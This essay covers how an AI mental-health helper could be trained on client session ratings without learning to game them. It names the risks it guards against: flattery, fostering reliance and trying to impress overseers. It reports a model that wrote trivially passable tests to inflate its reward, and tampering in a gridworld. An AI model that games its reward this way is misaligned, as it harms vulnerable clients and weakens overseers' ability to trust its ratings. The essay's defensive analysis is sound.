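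To test an alert, researchers can randomize only the people it flags. *Proof of Concept for an Adaptive Treatment Strategy to Prevent Failures* (2019) used this method with 251 insomnia patients in online therapy. A partly automated system assessed early whose treatment was likely to fail. Those at risk either continued the same treatment or got an adapted one. Because the system had flagged both groups, a difference between them would come from the response to the alert.

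*Randomized controlled trial on feedback-informed internet-delivered psychodynamic therapy for adolescents with depression* planned the same comparison. An algorithm flagged participants in week 3, and therapists could then offer weekly chats, phone calls, reminders or shorter modules. The trial recruited too few participants to answer the question.

In the lifestyle app pilot reported in *Feasibility of the "LvL UP" trial*, one strategy kept everyone on the app, and another added three sessions with a human coach for people who hadn't responded after four weeks. Compared with a control group, distress changed by −0.94 points with the app alone and by −0.72 with coaching added. Both confidence intervals included zero, so the pilot gives no sign that coaching helped, but it was too small to rule out a benefit.

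In human therapy, where the evidence is better, alerts seemed to work best alongside support tools. A clinician who gets an alert about Nora should therefore also get the transcript and her answers to the individual questions. A summary from the helper wouldn't be enough, because it might leave out the helper's own mistakes.

### Choosing from a list that clinicians have approved

A contextual bandit is an algorithm that learns from immediate results which option suits which kind of person. Clinicians could approve a list of options for Nora's next session, such as breathing practice, going over her thoughts about fainting, or planning a train ride. The bandit would pick one, and the helper would carry it out. Her rating would then change how often the bandit picks that option for similar clients, but not how the helper talks.

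*Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) describes the general procedure. The algorithm keeps a working model of

expected reward = f(client's characteristics, option)

and uses it to set the probability of each option. After each result it updates the model, often by pooling data from all participants. It shouldn't always choose the option that currently looks best, since a few unlucky results could then rule out a good option for ever. A common solution, Thompson sampling, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.

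Suppose breathing practice has averaged 34 on the SRS and going over thoughts has averaged 35, each over ten sessions with similar clients. If ratings vary as much as they did in the Dutch clinic that Kamp and colleagues studied, there is about a 66% chance that going over thoughts is really better, so the algorithm picks it about two times in three. If the averages are the same after 100 sessions of each, the algorithm picks going over thoughts 91% of the time.

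Nora won't have 100 sessions of any one method. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a study of messages that encourage exercise, also had little data from each person. Each participant got a message every day for 28 days, produced by one of five methods chosen at random, so they got fewer than six messages from each method on average. The study's bandits therefore learned from all participants together. A bandit for therapy would also have to learn mainly from clients like Nora, with a small adjustment for Nora herself.

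#### Trials of adaptive methods

In *Brief Digital Interventions for Psychological Distress*, Newby, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a bandit algorithm to assign 1,282 distressed Australian students to two-week app programs of mindfulness, physical activity, sleep advice or, as a control, mood surveys. The trial ran in 12 rounds. The first divided students equally among the programs, and after that the algorithm favored whichever program had worked best for earlier students with the same level of distress (mild, moderate or severe).

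Among severely distressed students, physical activity beat the control by 0.62 standard deviations and mindfulness beat it by 0.53, while sleep advice had little effect. Among mildly distressed students, physical activity beat the control by 0.58 and sleep advice beat it by 0.47. There were no significant differences among moderately distressed students. Only 93 students ended up in the control group. Newby and colleagues calculate that a trial with fixed groups would have needed 1,752 students to detect the smallest effect they found significant.

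A bandit algorithm can learn from short-term results which program suits which group. But the one in this trial adapted only to the severity of students' distress, and it assigned each student only once, so a student whose program wasn't helping did not get a different one during the two weeks. It also assigned 180 severely distressed students to mindfulness and only 79 to physical activity, although physical activity had slightly better results, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial had no comparison group that got the same programs by another method, so it can't show that students did better because a bandit chose for them.

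*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports a California trial that included that comparison, with 168 people who had diabetes and symptoms of depression. One group got daily text messages that a bandit algorithm chose to increase the next day's steps. Another got messages chosen at random from the same collection, and a third got only a weekly question about mood. Over 24 weeks, daily steps rose by 19% with the bandit's messages, 1.6% with random messages and 3.9% with the weekly question.

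| | Estimated daily steps at start | Gain | At end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages chosen by the bandit | 3,197 | 606 | 3,803 |
| Messages chosen at random | 3,698 | 59 | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood question only | 3,480 | 136 | 3,616 |

The bandit's group started lowest and finished about level with the others. The groups improved at significantly different rates, though their starting differences were not statistically significant. But people who start low often improve anyway, which is hard to separate from the effect of the messages. The bandit also sent more messages, skipping the motivational message 9.3% of the time, compared with 24.3% for random choice. More messages probably don't explain the whole result, since people with random messages improved no faster than people who got almost none. Aguilera and colleagues report step counts for this trial, but not whether depression improved.

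*Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Newman and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 278 veterans that comes closer to Nora's case, because the treatment changed from week to week. All the veterans were given ten weeks of cognitive behavioral therapy for chronic back pain. One group was offered ten 45-minute phone sessions with a therapist. The others answered a short automated call every day, and a reinforcement-learning system used their answers to recommend 45 minutes with a therapist, 15 minutes with a therapist, or a recorded message for each week.

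After three months, the adaptive group scored 0.72 points better on a 24-point disability scale, with a confidence interval from 2.06 better to 0.62 worse. This showed that the adaptive treatment wasn't meaningfully worse. At six months, 37% of the adaptive group had improved by a clinically meaningful amount, compared with 19% of the others, and therapists had spent less than half as much time on the adaptive group. Neuroscience News reports that 82% of the adaptive group completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% of the others.

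This is the most encouraging result of the three, but the two groups differed in more than the algorithm. The daily calls may have helped by themselves, and a recorded message is easier to fit into a week than a 45-minute appointment. Comparison with a group given the same three formats by a fixed rule would have shown what the algorithm's learning added.

#### What the approved list prevents

The algorithms in these trials used steps, distress or symptoms as feedback, rather than how much people liked a session. A bandit that used Nora's SRS ratings could still learn to favor what she rates highly, but it could choose only from the options on its list. Clinicians would leave flattery and fostering reliance, the two harmful options in the invented table, off that list. Of the other two, ordinary support scores 0 on the day and planned exposure, the train ride, scores −2, so the bandit would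 still choose ordinary support.

Optimizing over a longer horizon is less dangerous when the list of options is restricted. Suppose the bandit chooses a six-session program and learns from all six ratings. Exposure totals +3 and support totals 0. Fostering reliance would have totaled +4, but it isn't on the list, so the bandit picks exposure. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* notes that developers can design the reward so that a bandit approximates full reinforcement learning, which might be an advantage here.

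The protection depends on which options are on the list and what the system is set to maximize. "An extra check-in whenever you feel anxious" sounds like good care, and a clinician might approve it, though it could foster reliance. *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health* (2023) applied bandits to text messages to increase engagement, and maximizing engagement over a long horizon would favor such check-ins. Developers would also have to keep the ratings from training the language model that carries out the option, or the model could learn to flatter Nora during an approved exercise.

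### Adding a forecast from a clinician or an agreed plan

A restricted list can't cover everything worth saying in a session. Developers could instead let the helper learn freely and add a clinician's approval to the session rating, as in MONA. The clinician would approve what they expect to help the client in the long run, which would still reward the helper for encouraging difficult work.

As before, accurate forecasts of Nora's next five ratings are −5 for flattery and +5 for exposure. Suppose the clinician has already ruled out fostering reliance, which would otherwise come first.

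| | Today's rating | Accurate forecast | Total | Forecast that misses flattery's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattery | +3 | −5 | −2 | 0 | **+3** |
| Planned exposure | −2 | +5 | **+3** | +5 | **+3** |

With accurate forecasts, exposure scores clearly higher than flattery. If the clinician recognizes the value of exposure but misses the harm of flattery, both score 3, and training does not favor the train ride. That mistake is easy to make because flattery can look like warmth in a transcript.

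Exposure is five points behind flattery in today's rating, so its forecast has to be more than five points higher for it to win. With accurate forecasts, it is ten points higher. A cautious clinician can also erase exposure's overall lead by halving both forecasts because the future is uncertain. Exposure then gets −2 + 2.5 and flattery gets 3 − 2.5, which is 0.5 each. Developers could give the clinician's forecasts more weight than Nora's rating, but the helper would then adapt less to Nora.

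Farquhar and colleagues tested inaccurate forecasts in their simulated world with the camera by adding noise to perfect ones. The myopic agent behaved as intended more consistently when the forecasts were better. With noisy forecasts, it needed a longer horizon to do its task well, and longer horizons made tampering more likely. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave good performance without tampering. But this world was a grid with two boxes, and the researchers could see which horizon worked. Therapists fail to identify most of the clients who will get worse, so developers of a helper would be under pressure to lengthen the horizon without knowing how long it can safely be.

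The helper would also have a reason to impress the clinician. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it, but they warn that this can make gaming within a single step more likely. In Nora's case, it might be safer for the clinician to judge the conversation without the helper's explanation. She can take her time, since Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to be based on slow work, such as a research project, as long as it doesn't use the actual outcome.

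The number of replies the clinician would have to score is a serious obstacle. At about two dozen replies per session, 10,000 sessions contain some 240,000. Developers would probably train a model on a sample of the clinician's scores and let it score the rest, but the small experiment with learned approval in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* mostly produced agents that couldn't do the task.

The overseer, or a model, could score sessions partly against a plan that Nora has endorsed. In her first week, before the helper has had much influence on her, she and a clinician might agree that she will take her son two stops by train within two months. Each session is then scored by whether it brings her closer to that goal. This is easier to judge than her future well-being, and the plan reflects her own aims. Clients can make choices like this early on. In *Personalized Transdiagnostic Cognitive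 Behavior Therapy With Midtreatment Stepped Care*, a Swedish feasibility study, university students chose whether to focus on anxiety or depression and picked three further modules from a list of eight.

But Nora may want to travel and still reject every step that involves a train. Her aims may also change for good reasons. She should revise the plan with somebody other than the helper, because the helper could benefit from talking her into an easier one.

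### Using later outcomes as an audit

The last design is a check on the others. Developers measure Nora's symptoms and daily life at six months but never use the results in training, so the helper isn't trained to get a good score by making her stop wanting to travel. They compare the helper with another version or with ordinary care, and withdraw it if its clients do worse.

Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how an audit can catch a misleadingly high reward. A language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for writing valid tests, even if they were too easy, and for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so almost any code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers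 had kept out of training. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

Nora's helper can influence how she judges her sessions, much as the model could influence its own tests. The audit should therefore include things the helper has had little chance to influence, such as whether she took a train last month. De Jong and colleagues recommend that feedback research also measure quality of life and how people manage at work or school, which would be useful in an audit too.

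If developers penalize each failure the audit detects, they may end up with a helper whose failures the audit can't detect. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to giving weak antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Developers would do better to treat a bad result as a reason to withdraw the version and rethink its training.

Choosing among versions by their audit results brings back some of the incentive, as the selection experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest. It can also pick a winner by luck. If ten equally good versions each have 200 clients, the one with the best results will on average look about 0.11 standard deviations better than it is. That is most of the 0.15 that feedback adds in human therapy, so developers should test the winner again on new clients.

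An audit comparing two versions would need final scores from about 700 clients per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. In the Australian trial by Newby and colleagues, half of the students assigned a program completed the 12-week follow-up. At that rate, developers would have to enroll about 1,400 clients per version, and they would get the result months after the first clients started.

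### The designs side by side

The ratings in this table are judgments based on the arguments above.

| | Personalization | Remaining gaming | Beneficial influence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying therapists who use the forms | Moderate, if the transcripts include enough responses to low scores | Low, apart from habits the base model already had | Whatever the recorded therapists didn't do |
| Alerts to a clinician | Low until an alert, then as good as the clinician | Low, unless alerts count against the helper | Little, but help may come late |
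| Bandit with approved options | Moderate, mostly by type of client | Favors pleasant options on the list | Exposure, if only today's rating counts, and anything not on the list |
| Session rating plus forecast | Potentially high | Flattery that the overseer misses, and efforts to impress the overseer | Useful work whose value the overseer can't foresee |
| Outcome audit | None by itself | Low, if developers rarely use it to choose versions | None directly |

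Developers can combine several of these approaches. A helper could copy feedback-informed therapists, send alerts to a clinician and have its outcomes audited without any rating being used as a reward. Developers could also add a bandit, which would need its own limits. Adding the rating to the language model's reward is the largest step, because the model can then learn ways of pleasing Nora that no clinician has listed.

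### Who collects the ratings

All five designs need honest scores, and the helper shouldn't ask for them itself. If it introduces the form with "I hope today felt useful", it has already influenced the answer. A clinic or research group could show the form on a separate screen, collect the progress score before the helper speaks, and close the conversation before asking for the alliance score. Automated calls could also collect the scores, as they did for patients' daily symptom reports in the trial by Piette and colleagues.

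The last five minutes of a session still affect its ratings even when the form is kept separate. The outside party could ask a random sample of clients to rate the same session again the next day. If ratings fall sharply overnight for one version of the helper but not for another, the first version may be good mainly at ending sessions. Human reviewers could also search transcripts for mentions of the form.

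Nora may answer differently when the helper reads her scores. For example, she might mark a line low to get the helper to change the subject. That is a good use of the form, but it makes the scores weaker evidence of her progress. So developers could let the helper read the session forms and also give clients occasional questionnaires that only the auditors see.

### Clients who leave

A high average rating is weak evidence of success if dissatisfied clients have dropped out. Suppose 100 clients start, 60 answer the questionnaire at six months, and 40 of those have improved. The improvement rate is 67% among those who answered, but among everyone who started it could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the missing clients improved, to 80%, if they all did. Auditors should report that range and phone a random sample of the missing clients to narrow it.

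The phone calls matter because people leave for opposite reasons. Nora might stop because she is traveling again or because the helper wore her out, and her last rating may not show which. Completion rates are also ambiguous. In Piette's trial, more of the adaptive group finished ten weeks, but some of their weeks required only a recorded message. Analysts can also leave out the people who quit. In the step-count trial, Aguilera and colleagues excluded nine people with too few days of data. That is reasonable when testing whether an algorithm can learn, but in an audit it could hide early dropouts.

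### Planned endings

Therapists usually plan the end of treatment with the client, reviewing progress, practicing what the client has learned and preparing for difficulties. An app can continue indefinitely, even if it fosters reliance, or disappear overnight. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, argue that developers of mental health helpers should plan endings from the start. When an ending is foreseeable, they suggest giving notice and tapering the support. When it isn't, they say the helper should at least explain what is happening, sum up the client's progress and help make a plan for coping without it. For people at high risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts, they want longer tapering and human contact.

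For Nora, the helper might meet her weekly for ten weeks and monthly for three months, then stop unless she and a clinician decide to continue. That way, the decision to extend doesn't depend on the helper's persuasion. The gaps between monthly sessions also help the auditors distinguish exposure from reliance. Both can produce the same ratings while the sessions continue, but after a month without the helper, Nora should be taking trains if the exposure is working and waiting for the next session if she is relying on the helper.

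A setback after the last session could still have several causes. Kelly and colleagues mention relapse, loss of support and a treatment whose effects don't last. Auditors would need a comparison group to tell these apart from reliance. Kelly and colleagues also think some form of continued access may be better than even a well-planned complete stop. Their paper is a proposal, not a trial, so we don't know how much tapering would help.

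Kelly and colleagues also count a sudden change in the helper as a kind of ending, because a model update can make the app respond like a stranger even though it still runs. This complicates the audit. If a version is found to foster reliance, developers should replace it, but replacing it without warning will most hurt the clients who rely on it most.
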